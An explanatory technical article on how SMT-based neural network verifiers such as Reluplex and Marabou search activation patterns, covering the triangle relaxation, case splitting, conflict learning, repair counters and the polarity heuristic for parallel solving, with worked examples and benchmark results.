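# Case splitting, local search and conflict learning in SMT-based neural network verifiers

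## Verification queries, ReLU phases and the search tree

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network meets a specification on every input in some region. Such a proof can establish, for example, that a collision-avoidance network never reports "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead. One family of verification tools builds on satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), a branch of automated reasoning that combines true/false logic with arithmetic. Its best-known members are Reluplex, published in 2017, and Marabou, the open-source framework that followed it. Given enough time, a tool of this kind produces either a proof or a concrete input for which the network violates the specification. This can take a long time because the number of cases to examine can double with every neuron, and the running time depends heavily on how the tool searches through them.

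### Networks, phases and queries

A feed-forward network computes its outputs layer by layer. Each neuron forms a weighted sum of values from earlier layers, adds a constant and applies an activation function to the result, z. In a ReLU network this function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which is linear on each side of zero. When z is positive, the neuron is in its active phase and outputs z. When z is negative, it is in its inactive phase and outputs zero. At z = 0 both phases give an output of zero, so the neuron can be treated as being in either.

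Apart from its ReLUs, the network is linear. Fixing the phase of every ReLU therefore makes the network a single linear function, and a linear programming (LP) solver can then determine whether any input satisfies a set of linear conditions. A choice of phase for every ReLU is called an activation pattern, and a network with n ReLUs has 2ⁿ of them.

A verifier checks a property by looking for a counterexample. Suppose the property requires every input in some region to lead to an acceptable output. A counterexample is then an input in the region with an unacceptable output. To look for one, the verifier builds a query from the network's equations, the constraints that describe the region and the negation of the output condition. *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities* (Wu, Zeljić and colleagues, 2022) writes the query with two variables per hidden neuron, one for the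 value before the activation function and one for the value after. If some assignment of numbers satisfies all the constraints, the query is SAT and the assignment contains a counterexample. If no assignment does, the query is UNSAT and the property holds, which is the result the network's designer hopes for. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) shows that the problem is NP-complete even for simple properties, so nobody expects an algorithm that is fast on all queries.

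A query small enough to solve by eye makes the rest easier to follow. It has one input x between −1 and 1 and two ReLUs. The first receives x and outputs a₁. The second receives −x and outputs a₂. (The running example in the Reluplex paper has the same pair of hidden neurons.) The property under test is that a₁ + a₂ always stays below 0.8, so the query asks for numbers with

−1 ≤ x ≤ 1, a₁ = ReLU(x), a₂ = ReLU(−x), a₁ + a₂ ≥ 0.8.

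Such numbers exist, so the query is SAT. One of the two outputs is always zero and the other is |x|, so a₁ + a₂ = |x|, and x = 0.9 is a counterexample. A verifier has to find the counterexample by calculation, without this shortcut.

### The triangle relaxation

An LP solver cannot represent max(z, 0) exactly because the function is not linear, and trying every activation pattern is infeasible for all but the smallest networks. Verifiers therefore start with an approximation. The most important one for SMT-based tools comes from *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017), and later papers call it the Planet relaxation, after Ehlers's verifier.

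Suppose the verifier knows that the input z of some ReLU lies between a lower bound l and an upper bound u, with l negative and u positive. In place of the exact equation a = ReLU(z), it imposes three inequalities on the output a:

- a ≥ 0
- a ≥ z
- a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The first two inequalities hold for any ReLU. The right-hand side of the third is the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u), and the graph of the ReLU never rises above it between l and u. Together the three inequalities enclose a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), which is the smallest convex region that contains the graph. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) finds this relaxation tighter than the one inside Reluplex.

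The triangle contains every input-output pair the neuron can produce, so the relaxed query keeps all the solutions of the original query and may add spurious ones. If the relaxed query has no solution, neither does the original, and a single LP call has proved the property. Otherwise, the verifier must check the solution it found against the actual ReLUs.

In the tiny query both ReLUs have bounds −1 and 1, so the third inequality becomes a₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2 for the first and a₂ ≤ (1 − x)/2 for the second. The LP solver may well return x = 0 with a₁ = a₂ = 0.5. This point satisfies the relaxation because both outputs are non-negative, at least as large as their inputs of zero, and no greater than 0.5. Their sum is 1, which is above 0.8. But a real ReLU with input zero outputs zero, so the network gives a₁ + a₂ = 0 at x = 0, and the point is a counterexample to the relaxation but not to the network.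 Each output is as far above the ReLU's graph as the triangle allows, since the gap is widest at z = 0, where it is −ul/(u − l), or 0.5 for these bounds.

The relaxation can still settle some queries on this network. Adding the two upper inequalities gives a₁ + a₂ ≤ 1 for every x, so if the query had required a sum of at least 1.2, the first LP call would have returned UNSAT and ended the search.

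The formula for the gap also shows why verifiers spend so much effort on bounds, since a narrower interval gives a smaller triangle. If the interval lies entirely on one side of zero, only one phase is possible, so the triangle disappears and the ReLU is fixed. A ReLU that could still be in either phase is unfixed. Interval arithmetic gives rough bounds with little computation by propagating the input ranges through the weighted sums. Ehlers then tightens these bounds by using the LP solver to find the smallest and largest value each neuron can take under the relaxation, with the query's condition on the output included. Tighter bounds give a tighter relaxation, which can give tighter bounds again, so he repeats the process until the improvement becomes small.

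### The complete search

When the relaxation leaves a query open, the verifier has to divide it. Wu and colleagues give the generic procedure in their 2022 paper:

1. Tighten the bounds on the neurons, and fix any ReLU whose new bounds allow only one phase.
2. Solve the relaxation. If it has no solution, return UNSAT.
3. If it has one, check that solution against the true ReLUs. If it satisfies them all, return SAT.
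4. Otherwise choose an unfixed ReLU, make one copy of the query in which it is active and one in which it is inactive, and run the whole procedure on each copy. Return SAT if either copy is SAT, and UNSAT if both are UNSAT.

Step 4 is a case split. The active copy gains the constraints z ≥ 0 and a = z, the inactive copy z ≤ 0 and a = 0. These are exact and linear, so the chosen ReLU no longer needs a triangle. Repeated splitting produces a tree whose nodes are search states, each consisting of the original query and the splits made on the way down to it. The search is complete because in the worst case it carries on until every ReLU is fixed, and at that point the LP describes the network exactly. (Most implementations use floating-point arithmetic, so rounding errors are a separate worry.)

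After the root relaxation of the tiny query returns its false solution, the verifier splits on the first ReLU. The active branch adds x ≥ 0 and a₁ = x. Bound tightening then places −x between −1 and 0, so the second ReLU must be inactive and a₂ = 0. The LP now requires x to be between 0.8 and 1, and because no approximation is left, any solution is a real counterexample. The search returns SAT without exploring the inactive branch.

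If each split settled only its own ReLU, the tree could have 2ⁿ leaves, one for each activation pattern. That makes four for the tiny query and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for a network with 300 ReLUs. Trees seldom get this large, because neurons depend on one another. The two ReLUs in the tiny query share an input, and one split decides both. In a deeper network, splitting on an early neuron narrows the ranges of the neurons it feeds, and some of those ranges may then lie entirely on one side of zero.

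The condition on the output can also fix ReLUs. Suppose the search makes the first ReLU of the tiny query inactive. Then a₁ = 0, so the requirement a₁ + a₂ ≥ 0.8 gives a₂ ≥ 0.8. The second ReLU must therefore be active, because only an active ReLU has a positive output. The verifier can infer this without using x. Ehlers points out that propagating bounds in this way takes time linear in the size of the network, far less than an LP call, and Planet does it after every decision.

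In experiments on aircraft networks with 300 ReLUs each, Katz and colleagues often found that after splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs, bound tightening eliminated the rest. But a full tree 30 levels deep still has about a billion leaves, so the search can run for days if it splits on the wrong neurons.

### One good leaf, or every leaf

*Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks* (Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2020) states that a query is SAT if some leaf is SAT, and UNSAT only if every leaf is UNSAT. With luck, the search on a SAT query can therefore go straight to a counterexample and leave almost the whole tree unbuilt, as it did above.

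For the other case, change the output condition of the tiny query to a₁ ≥ 0.4 and a₂ ≥ 0.4. No input achieves this, because one output is always zero, yet the false solution x = 0, a₁ = a₂ = 0.5 still satisfies the relaxation at the root. So the verifier splits on the first ReLU. In the active branch the second ReLU becomes inactive, and a₂ = 0 contradicts a₂ ≥ 0.4. This closes half the tree and proves nothing about the other half, where a counterexample could still be waiting. The verifier must open the inactive branch too and find that a₁ = 0 contradicts a₁ ≥ 0.4. Only then may it answer UNSAT. (A verifier that also tightens bounds from the output condition could avoid the split here. Both outputs must be positive, so both ReLUs must be active, which would need x ≥ 0.4 and −x ≥ 0.4 at once.)

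The direction heuristic, the rule for which phase to explore first, can determine how long a SAT query takes. In a plain search it makes no difference to an UNSAT query, because the solver must close both branches whichever it explores first. Solving time then depends on the total size of the tree, which is determined by how early each branch fails and by the branching heuristic, the rule that picks the ReLU to split on.

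### A SAT solver and a theory solver

So far a single procedure has handled the whole problem. SMT solvers usually divide the work between two procedures, in an architecture called DPLL(T). DPLL stands for Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland, who devised the underlying procedure for Boolean formulas in the early 1960s, and T stands for a theory such as linear arithmetic. Nieuwenhuis, Oliveras and Tinelli (2006) formulate both the Boolean procedure and its extension to theories as a small set of rules in *Solving SAT and SAT Modulo Theories*.

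A SAT solver handles the true/false choices, and a theory solver handles the weights and inequalities. For the tiny query, the SAT solver would have two variables, p₁ for "the first ReLU is active" and p₂ for "the second ReLU is active". When it sets p₁ to true, the theory solver adds x ≥ 0 and a₁ = x to its constraints, tightens the bounds and returns the consequence that p₂ must be false. If the constraints had become contradictory, the theory solver would have returned a conflict instead, and the SAT solver would have had to undo one of its choices.

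General-purpose SMT solvers have long used this architecture, but they do badly on neural networks. The obvious encoding turns each ReLU into an either/or statement and leaves the SAT solver to enumerate the cases, which Katz and colleagues consider practical only for very small networks. More recent solvers do little better. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) report in *PICID* that cvc5 failed to finish any query on the aircraft networks within two hours. Dedicated verifiers build ReLUs into the theory solver, so that it can relax them, derive bounds through them and postpone splitting on them.

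### What a conflict can teach

A verifier that keeps its Boolean choices in a SAT solver can use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL), the method behind most modern SAT solvers. When a branch of the search fails, CDCL finds the reason and stores it as a conflict clause, a rule that the rest of the search must satisfy.

Suppose a solver has three Boolean variables, p, q and r, and the rules "if q then p", "if p then r" and "if p then not r". It begins by guessing that q is true. The first rule then forces p to be true, and the second forces r to be true, which violates the third. A search without conflict learning would undo its guess and set q to false. It might well guess next that p is true, which would force r to be true and lead to the same contradiction.

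CDCL instead traces the contradiction back to its cause. The violated rule involves p and r, and r was true only because p was, so setting p to true leads to the contradiction whatever the value of q. The solver therefore adds the conflict clause "p is false", which follows from the original rules and so removes no solutions. The rule "if q then p" now forces q to be false, and the solver finishes with r free to take either value. In a problem with thousands of variables, one such clause can rule out the same mistake in many branches that the search has not reached yet. Marques-Silva, Lynce and Malik (2009), in *Conflict-driven clause learning SAT solvers*, rank clause learning among the most important changes in how SAT solvers handle industrial problems.

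The solver can use the same analysis to decide how far to back up. Katz and colleagues give the example of a search that is eight splits deep when it finds contradictory bounds. If the contradiction stems from split 5, the solver can discard splits 8, 7 and 6 without trying their other phases. This technique, called backjumping, saves work on the current path, whereas a stored clause can save work anywhere in the tree.

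In a network verifier, a conflict clause rules out a combination of phases that cannot occur in any solution. For the original tiny query, "the two ReLUs are not both active" is a valid clause, since both could be active only at x = 0, where the sum is zero. Good clauses are harder to find than in the Boolean example, where every forced value came with the rule that forced it. When an LP has no solution, this initially shows only that the splits made so far are jointly impossible. The verifier can list them all in a clause, but with 30 splits on the path, that clause excludes little beyond the branch that has just failed. Ehlers observes that often only a few of the splits caused the contradiction. A clause listing only those splits is much more useful, but finding them requires further analysis.

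### Three decisions

The generic search leaves three decisions to its designer, one of which is where to split. Wu and colleagues warned in 2020 that many splits achieve little because one or both of the resulting queries take about as long to solve as the original, or longer.

A verifier must also decide what to do at a search state before splitting. The generic procedure solves the relaxation once and splits if the solution violates some ReLU. Reluplex first tries several times to repair the violated ReLUs, and the later DeepSoI procedure runs a local search over activation patterns. Both methods can find a counterexample much sooner than splitting would, but they can also waste time at a state that contains none.

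The remaining decision is what to keep from a failed branch. A plain tree search records only that the branch is closed, while a search with clause learning also records why it failed, which takes time to work out.

### The benchmark networks

Researchers repeatedly test these strategies on a few families of networks. One family comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, whose developers explored replacing a lookup table of more than 2 GB with 45 small networks that need less than 3 MB. Each network has 5 inputs (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds), 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers, and 5 outputs that score the possible advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. The properties describe sensible advice in a given region of the airspace.

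MNIST classifiers identify handwritten digits in 28 × 28 greyscale images, so each network has 784 inputs. The three in the 2022 experiments of Wu and colleagues have between 512 and 1,536 ReLUs. The usual query tests robustness by checking whether small changes to any or all pixels of one image can make the network output a particular wrong digit. TaxiNet networks use an image taken from an aircraft to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line of a taxiway, and a controller uses the estimate to steer. The TaxiNet networks in the same experiments have between 688 and 2,752 ReLUs, and the queries check whether small changes to the image can shift the estimate by more than a set tolerance.

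Input splitting works better on networks with few inputs. On ACAS Xu, a verifier can split the range of an input, such as the distance to the other aircraft, instead of splitting on ReLUs, and bound tightening will then fix many ReLUs in each half. When the inputs are hundreds of pixels, halving the range of one pixel barely changes any neuron's bounds. Wu and colleagues found in 2020 that input splitting scales poorly on such networks for this reason, so they split on the ReLUs directly.

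## Reluplex: splitting a ReLU only after repeated repairs fail

Reluplex delays case splits as long as possible. Katz and colleagues built it on the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs that adjusts the variables' values step by step until all of them are within their bounds. Reluplex also allows a ReLU's output to be temporarily inconsistent with its input, since many ReLUs may not matter for the property.

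Once simplex has brought every variable within its bounds, Reluplex looks for a violated ReLU and repairs it by changing either its input or its output so that the two agree. The repair may push other variables out of bounds, so simplex runs again. The two steps alternate until no violation is left or simplex finds that the bounds cannot all hold.

Reluplex can solve the small query from the previous section (x between −1 and 1, a₁ = ReLU(x), a₂ = ReLU(−x), a₁ + a₂ ≥ 0.8) with one repair and no splits. It starts with every variable at zero. The sum is too small, so simplex might raise a₁ to 0.8, which leaves the first ReLU with an input of 0 and an output of 0.8. Reluplex repairs this by raising the input to 0.8. Simplex then has to move x to 0.8 and the second ReLU's input to −0.8. The second ReLU's output is already zero, which is correct for a negative input, so the query is SAT.

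### The repair counter

Repairs may never succeed, so Reluplex counts them separately for each ReLU and splits on a ReLU when its count reaches a threshold. Katz and colleagues set the threshold at 5, which worked well in their experiments. Simplex can change only some of its variables directly and calculates the rest from them, so it may have to swap two variables' roles before it can make a repair. Each such swap also adds one to their count.

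The counter also serves as the branching heuristic, because Reluplex next splits the first ReLU to reach the threshold. Katz and colleagues expected this to confine splits to the "problematic" ReLUs. The rule takes almost no extra computation, since the search already produces the counts. But a high count shows only that a ReLU has often been violated, not how many other ReLUs, if any, a split on it would fix.

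The threshold also guarantees that the search ends. With 300 ReLUs and a threshold of 5, Reluplex can take at most 4 × 300 = 1,200 counted steps before the next one must bring some ReLU to the threshold. Between repairs, Simplex can be run so that it always finishes, and a branch can contain at most 300 splits. A threshold of 20 would allow up to 5,700 counted steps before the first split. A higher threshold therefore allows more repairs that might find a counterexample, but wastes more time when none exists.

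Wu and colleagues' 2020 paper on parallel solving states that the original Reluplex paper used a splitting threshold of 20, but the Reluplex paper itself gives 5. The figure of 20 was probably Marabou's setting, because Wu and colleagues describe reducing Marabou's threshold from 20 to 1 for networks with at most ten inputs. A threshold of 1 allows almost no repairs before a split. Wu and colleagues chose it by trying combinations of parameters on a small subset of their benchmarks. They also switched on a stronger form of bound tightening for the same networks, so their results do not show how much the lower threshold contributed by itself.

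Splitting late can be slower on easy queries. Wu and colleagues compared Marabou with Neurify, a verifier that divides the input region eagerly. Neurify solved some queries very quickly but few after the first 1,500 seconds, whereas Marabou in its best configuration solved more in total. They suggest that Neurify's early splits produced an exponentially growing number of regions. This is plausible, but the two tools also calculate bounds differently.

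Katz and colleagues describe another way to avoid a split. If a ReLU's input can fall below zero only by a very small amount, the solver can raise the lower bound to zero and treat the ReLU as active. Any counterexample it then finds is real, because the change only removes possible solutions. An UNSAT result does not prove that the original query is UNSAT, since the solver may have removed the only counterexample.

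### How much splitting ACAS Xu required

Katz and colleagues noted that Reluplex often had to split on only about 10% of the ReLUs. They also recorded the deepest nesting of splits for each property, averaged over the networks they tested. These averages ranged from 21 to 69, or 7% to 23% of the ReLUs. They are compatible with the 10% figure because they describe the deepest branch of each search, and most branches would have been shallower.

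The table gives five of the properties, with the totals for splits and time divided by the number of networks.

| Property | Result | Deepest nesting | Splits per network | Time per network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower aircraft directly ahead, moving away: never "clear of conflict" | UNSAT on 42 networks | 21 | 570 | 5 minutes |
| Aircraft directly ahead, approaching: never "clear of conflict" | UNSAT on 42 networks | 22 | 1,240 | 11 minutes |
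| Distant, slow aircraft: score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | UNSAT on 41 networks, timeout on 4 | 47 | 37,100 | 2.7 hours |
| Distant aircraft: advice is "clear of conflict" | UNSAT on 1 network | 50 | 548,000 | 50 hours |
| Large vertical separation, previous advice "weak left": advice is "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | SAT on 1 network | 69 | 117,000 | 11 hours |

(The split and time averages in the third row cover only the 41 networks that Reluplex solved.)

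A full binary tree 47 levels deep would have about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ leaves, so Reluplex closed nearly all branches long before that depth. The number of splits still rises steeply with depth. The first two properties restrict the other aircraft to a narrow region straight ahead, while the distant-aircraft property in the fourth row covers a large part of the airspace. A larger region gives wider bounds, which leave more ReLUs that could be either active or inactive.

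The last row shows that a SAT query can also be slow. On easier SAT queries, Reluplex did much better than the general-purpose solvers of the time. Katz and colleagues ran it on eight queries that asked whether one output of a network could reach a given value, with a limit of four hours each. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, solved three in about a second each, and its logs showed that it had avoided case splits on these. It timed out on the other five, where it needed to split. Of the four SMT solvers tested, two solved two queries each and the others solved none. These results are consistent with the idea that repairs can find a counterexample without much splitting, but they do not prove it, because the paper gives no split counts for these eight queries.

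### Undoing several splits at once

Reluplex uses backjumping when bound tightening gives some variable a lower bound above its upper bound.

Reluplex often finds contradictions late because it tightens the bounds of only one of the variables involved in each swap and goes through all the equations only once every few thousand swaps. Going through them all more often would take too much time.

Suppose a search is eight splits deep, and the query requires an output y to be at least 1. The network's equations include y = a + b, where a and b are the outputs of two ReLUs. Split 2 made the first ReLU inactive, so a = 0, and split 5 made the second inactive, so b = 0. After split 5, y could only be 0, so the branch could no longer satisfy the query. But Reluplex did not check this equation at the time, and made splits 6, 7 and 8 on other ReLUs. Only then does it calculate that y is at most 0,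 which contradicts the query's requirement.

A solver that undid only the latest split would now try the other phase of split 8. The equation y = a + b still holds there, with a and b both zero, so that branch must fail too. The solver would then try the other phase of split 7, then of split 6, and each of these branches might split further before the solver examined the equation again. If every branch reached the same depth as the first, the solver would close seven more leaves for a reason it had already found.

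Reluplex instead traces the contradiction to split 5 and discards splits 8, 7 and 6 together. It keeps splits 1 to 4 and moves to the other phase of split 5, where the second ReLU is active and b can be positive. To do this, the solver must track which split each bound depends on.

The saving ends there, because Reluplex does not store the reason for the failure. In this example, the query's own constraints rule out any solution in which both ReLUs are inactive, so splits 1, 3 and 4 play no part in the contradiction. If the search later backs up to split 1, tries its other phase and again makes both ReLUs inactive, Reluplex must find the same contradiction again, possibly after more useless splits. A conflict clause ruling out that pair of phases would have prevented this. Katz and colleagues left more advanced conflict analysis to future work, and *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues,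 2024) still describes full clause learning in Marabou as an ongoing effort.

### Repairs that go in circles

The repair of the tiny query succeeded because Reluplex happened to change the right variable. When the first ReLU had an input of 0 and an output of 0.8, Reluplex could also have repaired it by lowering the output a₁ to 0. The ReLU would then be correct, but the sum a₁ + a₂ would fall to 0, and the query requires at least 0.8. Simplex could restore the sum by raising a₁ to 0.8 again, which would bring back the assignment Reluplex had just repaired.

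The solver can repeat these two steps until the counter stops it. Interval bounds do not help, because they allow a₁ and a₂ to take any value between 0 and 1. After a split on the first ReLU, simplex can no longer raise a₁ in the active branch without also raising x, so it moves both to 0.8 and finds the counterexample.

In larger networks the cycle can pass through many ReLUs, with each repair violating another one further along. Wu and colleagues (2022) identify this as the weakness of Reluplex. A repaired assignment may violate the linear constraints, so the solver can alternate between repairs and LP calls without converging, and only a split ends the cycle. This happens because Reluplex repairs one ReLU at a time and doesn't measure whether the whole assignment is getting closer to a solution.

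No sequence of repairs can satisfy an UNSAT query, but the attempts can still help because Reluplex tightens bounds while simplex is running. A tighter bound may fix a ReLU's phase or expose a contradiction. DeepSoI later replaced these repairs with a search guided by the total violation across all ReLUs. Wu and colleagues report that it had become Marabou's default by 2024.

### How the first Marabou divided its queries

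The first version of Marabou, released in 2019, reimplemented Reluplex with its own simplex engine. It still used a repair counter to decide when to split. At the start of each round, it checked whether any ReLU had needed too many repairs and, if so, split on that ReLU. Otherwise it dealt with contradictory bounds, then violated linear constraints, and only then violated ReLUs.

Marabou can also divide the input region before any counter reaches its threshold. In this mode, if it doesn't solve a query within a time limit, it cuts the region into several parts and makes each one a separate query with a longer limit. For example, with a first limit of 5 seconds, four parts per cut and a growth factor of 1.5, each part gets 7.5 seconds. If a part times out, Marabou cuts it into four again and gives each new part 11.25 seconds. The growing limit gives hard regions more time and keeps the solver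 from cutting them up endlessly. The parts are independent, so different processors can work on them at once.

For the tiny query, one cut at x = 0 fixes the phases of both ReLUs. On the right half, the first ReLU is active and the second inactive, and on the left half the phases are reversed. With several inputs, the solver must also choose which one to cut. The obvious rule is to cut the input with the widest range. The 2019 version could instead run the network on many sample points to guide the choice, but Wu and colleagues found that this added considerable overhead. They report that both rules work reasonably well when a network has only a few inputs.

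Their 2020 experiments compared Marabou's sequential search on one processor core with input division on eight cores, allowing an hour per query. On 180 ACAS Xu queries, input division raised the number solved from 141 to 175, though part of this gain must come from the additional cores. On the image networks, input division solved fewer queries than sequential search despite the additional cores. The number solved fell from 175 to 144 of 200 queries on small taxiway networks, and from 151 to 97 of 300 on MNIST digits. With so many pixels as inputs, dividing the input can produce several queries that are each nearly as hard as the original.

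## Polarity: choosing balanced splits for parallel solving

Marabou first divided a query among processors by splitting the ranges of the network's inputs, which worked on ACAS Xu but failed on image networks. In 2020, Wu and colleagues kept the parallel scheme but let it split on ReLUs instead. The solver then has to choose among hundreds of ReLUs, and a poor choice can leave one processor with nearly the whole query while another finishes almost immediately. To avoid this, they choose ReLUs using polarity, which measures how evenly zero divides a ReLU's input range.

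### Split-and-Conquer

Wu and colleagues call the parallel scheme Split-and-Conquer. They took the idea from cube-and-conquer, which tackles very hard Boolean problems by splitting a formula into many parts and giving each part to a SAT solver. The network version first splits the query into N₀ parts. As in the first Marabou, any part that times out is split again, here into N new parts whose time limit is F times longer. The search returns SAT as soon as one part is found to be SAT, and UNSAT once every part is proved UNSAT.

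In the main experiments, N₀ was eight, the number of processor cores, N was 4 and F was 1.5. The first time limit, in seconds, was a tenth of the network's size, or 30 seconds for an ACAS Xu network if size means the number of ReLUs. ReLU splitting needs three levels of splits to make eight parts and two more to divide a part into four. The solver uses polarity to choose these splits at the top of the tree, and Reluplex's repair counter to choose the later splits inside each part.

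A call that times out is mostly wasted, because the solver starts again on the smaller parts. Wu and colleagues prove that when the query is UNSAT and N is at most N₀, fewer than 1/N of the calls time out.

Their proof draws the run as a tree with the original query at the root. Suppose first that N₀ equals N. Every node that timed out has N children, and the other nodes have none, so t timeouts give Nt edges. A tree always has one more node than it has edges, which makes the number of nodes n = Nt + 1. The share that timed out is then

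t/n = (1 − 1/n)/N < 1/N.

If N₀ is larger than N, the root has N₀ − N extra children. These increase n but not t, so the share of calls that time out is even smaller. With N = 4, that share is less than a quarter.

The proof needs N ≤ N₀ because it counts the root as a timeout. With N₀ = 2 and N = 4, a run in which both initial parts finish has three nodes, one of which (the root) counts as a timeout. That share, one third, is above 1/N. But Split-and-Conquer never runs the solver on the undivided query. If t counts only real timeouts, there are N₀ + Nt calls, and t/(N₀ + Nt) is below 1/N for any N₀.

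The bound limits the number of wasted calls, but those calls can still take up most of the processor time. Suppose three of the eight initial parts time out after 30 seconds each and all twelve of their smaller parts finish. Only 3 of the 20 calls (15%) timed out, but if the other 17 took two seconds each, the timeouts used 90 of the 124 seconds of processor time.

### Measuring balance

A good split makes both parts easier than the original query, and for parallel solving it should also make them about equally hard. Wu and colleagues give the example of one split whose parts take 10 and 300 seconds to solve and another whose parts take 150 and 160 seconds. Both splits take 310 seconds on a single core, but on two cores the first takes 300 seconds and the second takes 160.

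The solver cannot know these times in advance. It could estimate them by trying each split and counting how many bounds become tighter, but this would be slow with hundreds of candidates. Polarity is a cheap substitute. If the input of a ReLU lies in [a, b], with a negative and b positive, its polarity is

p = (a + b)/(b − a).

The value lies between −1 and 1:

- For [−2, 1], p = (−2 + 1)/(1 + 2) = −1/3.
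- For [−1, 9], p = (−1 + 9)/(9 + 1) = 0.8.
- For [−3, 3], p = 0.

Splitting a ReLU with polarity p cuts its input interval at zero, leaving (1 + p)/2 of the interval in the active case and (1 − p)/2 in the inactive case. For [−1, 9], the active case keeps nine tenths of the interval, so it will probably be almost as hard as the original query. The inactive case keeps one tenth and fixes the output at zero, which gives neurons in later layers much tighter bounds. For [−3, 3], each case keeps half. The solver therefore prefers the ReLU whose polarity is closest to zero.

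Wu and colleagues choose only from the first 5% of the unfixed ReLUs, counting from the input side. A ReLU in an early layer feeds more of the network than one in a late layer, so splitting on it can tighten more bounds. If all 300 ReLUs of an ACAS Xu network are unfixed, there are 15 candidates, all in the first hidden layer, which has 50 ReLUs. As the search fixes these ReLUs, later ones become candidates.

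Polarity doesn't measure how wide an interval is. A ReLU with the range [−0.01, 0.01] has polarity 0, so the rule selects it over one with the range [−10, 9], whose polarity is about −0.05. Yet the maximum error of the triangle relaxation is 0.005 on the narrow ReLU and about 4.7 on the wide one. Splitting on the narrow one gives two balanced subproblems that may both be as hard as the original. Polarity also doesn't account for the weights on the neuron's outgoing connections, which determine how strongly the neuron affects the rest of the network.

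The same measure works for other activation functions with two linear pieces. Amir, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks*, apply it to the sign function, which outputs −1 for negative inputs and 1 otherwise. Networks built from this function need little memory because most of their values take a single bit. An input range of [−10, 10] should again give two similar parts, while [−10, 1] makes the positive part much smaller. They choose among the first five candidates instead of the first 5%.

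### Which phase to explore first

Wu and colleagues also use polarity as a direction heuristic. The solver explores the active phase first if the polarity is positive and the inactive phase first if it is negative. They reason that a solution is more likely to lie in the wider part of the range.

The two-ReLU query from the opening section shows the effect if its input x lies between −0.5 and 1 instead of −1 and 1. The query still asks for a₁ + a₂ ≥ 0.8, where a₁ = ReLU(x) and a₂ = ReLU(−x). The first ReLU now has polarity 1/3, so the solver starts with its active phase and can find the counterexample x = 0.9 there. If it started with the inactive phase, x would be at most zero, so a₁ would be zero and a₂ at most 0.5. The solver would have to rule out that branch before searching the active one.

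The solver uses the same heuristic to choose repairs. Suppose a ReLU has an input range of [−2, 1], and simplex has assigned it an input of −1 and an output of 1. The solver can either raise the input to 1 or lower the output to 0. The polarity is −1/3, which favours the inactive phase, so the solver lowers the output. When the range is symmetric, as in the original two-ReLU query, the polarity is zero and favours neither repair, so the solver could still choose the one that made Reluplex loop.

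### Fixing lopsided ReLUs in advance

In some networks, many ReLUs would split unevenly. Wu and colleagues try to remove these before the search begins, with a procedure called iterative propagation. For each unfixed ReLU, the solver temporarily assumes the phase with the smaller part of the range and tries to solve the resulting query within a short time limit, two seconds in the main experiments. If it proves the query UNSAT, the ReLU must be in the other phase, and the solver fixes it there permanently. If it reaches the time limit, it leaves the ReLU unfixed.

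In the example with x between −0.5 and 1, the solver would test the inactive phase of the first ReLU and find that a₁ + a₂ cannot reach 0.8. It would then fix this ReLU as active. This makes x non-negative, so the second ReLU must be inactive and no splits remain.

Fixing one ReLU can tighten the bounds of others, so the solver repeats its pass over the ReLUs until a whole pass fixes nothing. One pass over 300 ReLUs can take 600 seconds of processor time, or 75 seconds if the tests run in parallel on eight cores. For an easy query, this takes more time than it saves. On ACAS Xu, six SAT queries took 24 seconds in total without iterative propagation and 170 seconds with it.

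Wu and colleagues tested different time limits on 120 queries, using 32 cores for each query. Longer limits fixed more ReLUs, but beyond eight seconds per ReLU, the extra preparation no longer reduced the total time.

### The 2020 experiments

The main experiments used 680 queries: 180 on ACAS Xu, 200 on small taxiway networks called TinyTaxiNet and 300 on MNIST classifiers. The image networks were small, with 100 to 400 ReLUs. Each run had an hour of wall-clock time and eight cores, except sequential Marabou, which had one core.

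The table shows how many queries each configuration solved. "Best split type" means input splitting on ACAS Xu and ReLU splitting on the image networks. Wu and colleagues calculated the results for this configuration without additions from the two rows above it, rather than running it.

| Configuration | ACAS Xu (180) | TinyTaxiNet (200) | MNIST (300) | All (680) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential Marabou | 141 | 175 | 151 | 467 |
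| Input splitting | 175 | 144 | 97 | 416 |
| ReLU splitting | 170 | 181 | 203 | 554 |
| Best split type | 175 | 181 | 203 | 559 |
| Best split type, direction heuristic | 176 | 181 | 209 | 566 |
| Best split type, iterative propagation | 175 | 183 | 204 | 562 |
| Best split type, both additions | 176 | 184 | 214 | 574 |
| Neurify | 172 | 181 | 180 | 533 |

Input splitting does only slightly better than ReLU splitting on ACAS Xu, and the difference comes from one property, which limits the "clear of conflict" score for a distant, slow aircraft. Input splitting proved this property on 42 networks and ReLU splitting on 37. The two methods solved the same number of queries on the other three properties.

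On the image networks, input splitting did worse than the sequential solver only on UNSAT queries. On MNIST, it solved 78 of these, compared with 140 for the sequential solver, but it found 19 counterexamples to the sequential solver's 11. Splitting the input region gives a solver more places to look for a counterexample, but a proof requires it to rule out counterexamples in every part.

ReLU splitting did better than the sequential solver on all three families. The improvement was greatest on the deepest MNIST network, with 20 layers of 20 ReLUs, where the number of problems solved rose from 30 to 59. On the smallest MNIST network, with 10 layers of 10 ReLUs, it rose from 82 to 92.

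The sequential solver is a weak baseline because it had only an eighth of the processor time. The extra cores may have contributed as much as the splits to the 87 additional queries that ReLU splitting solved. Input splitting is a better comparison because it used the same eight cores, and ReLU splitting solved 143 more image queries than it did. For networks with many inputs, this is strong evidence for splitting on ReLUs.

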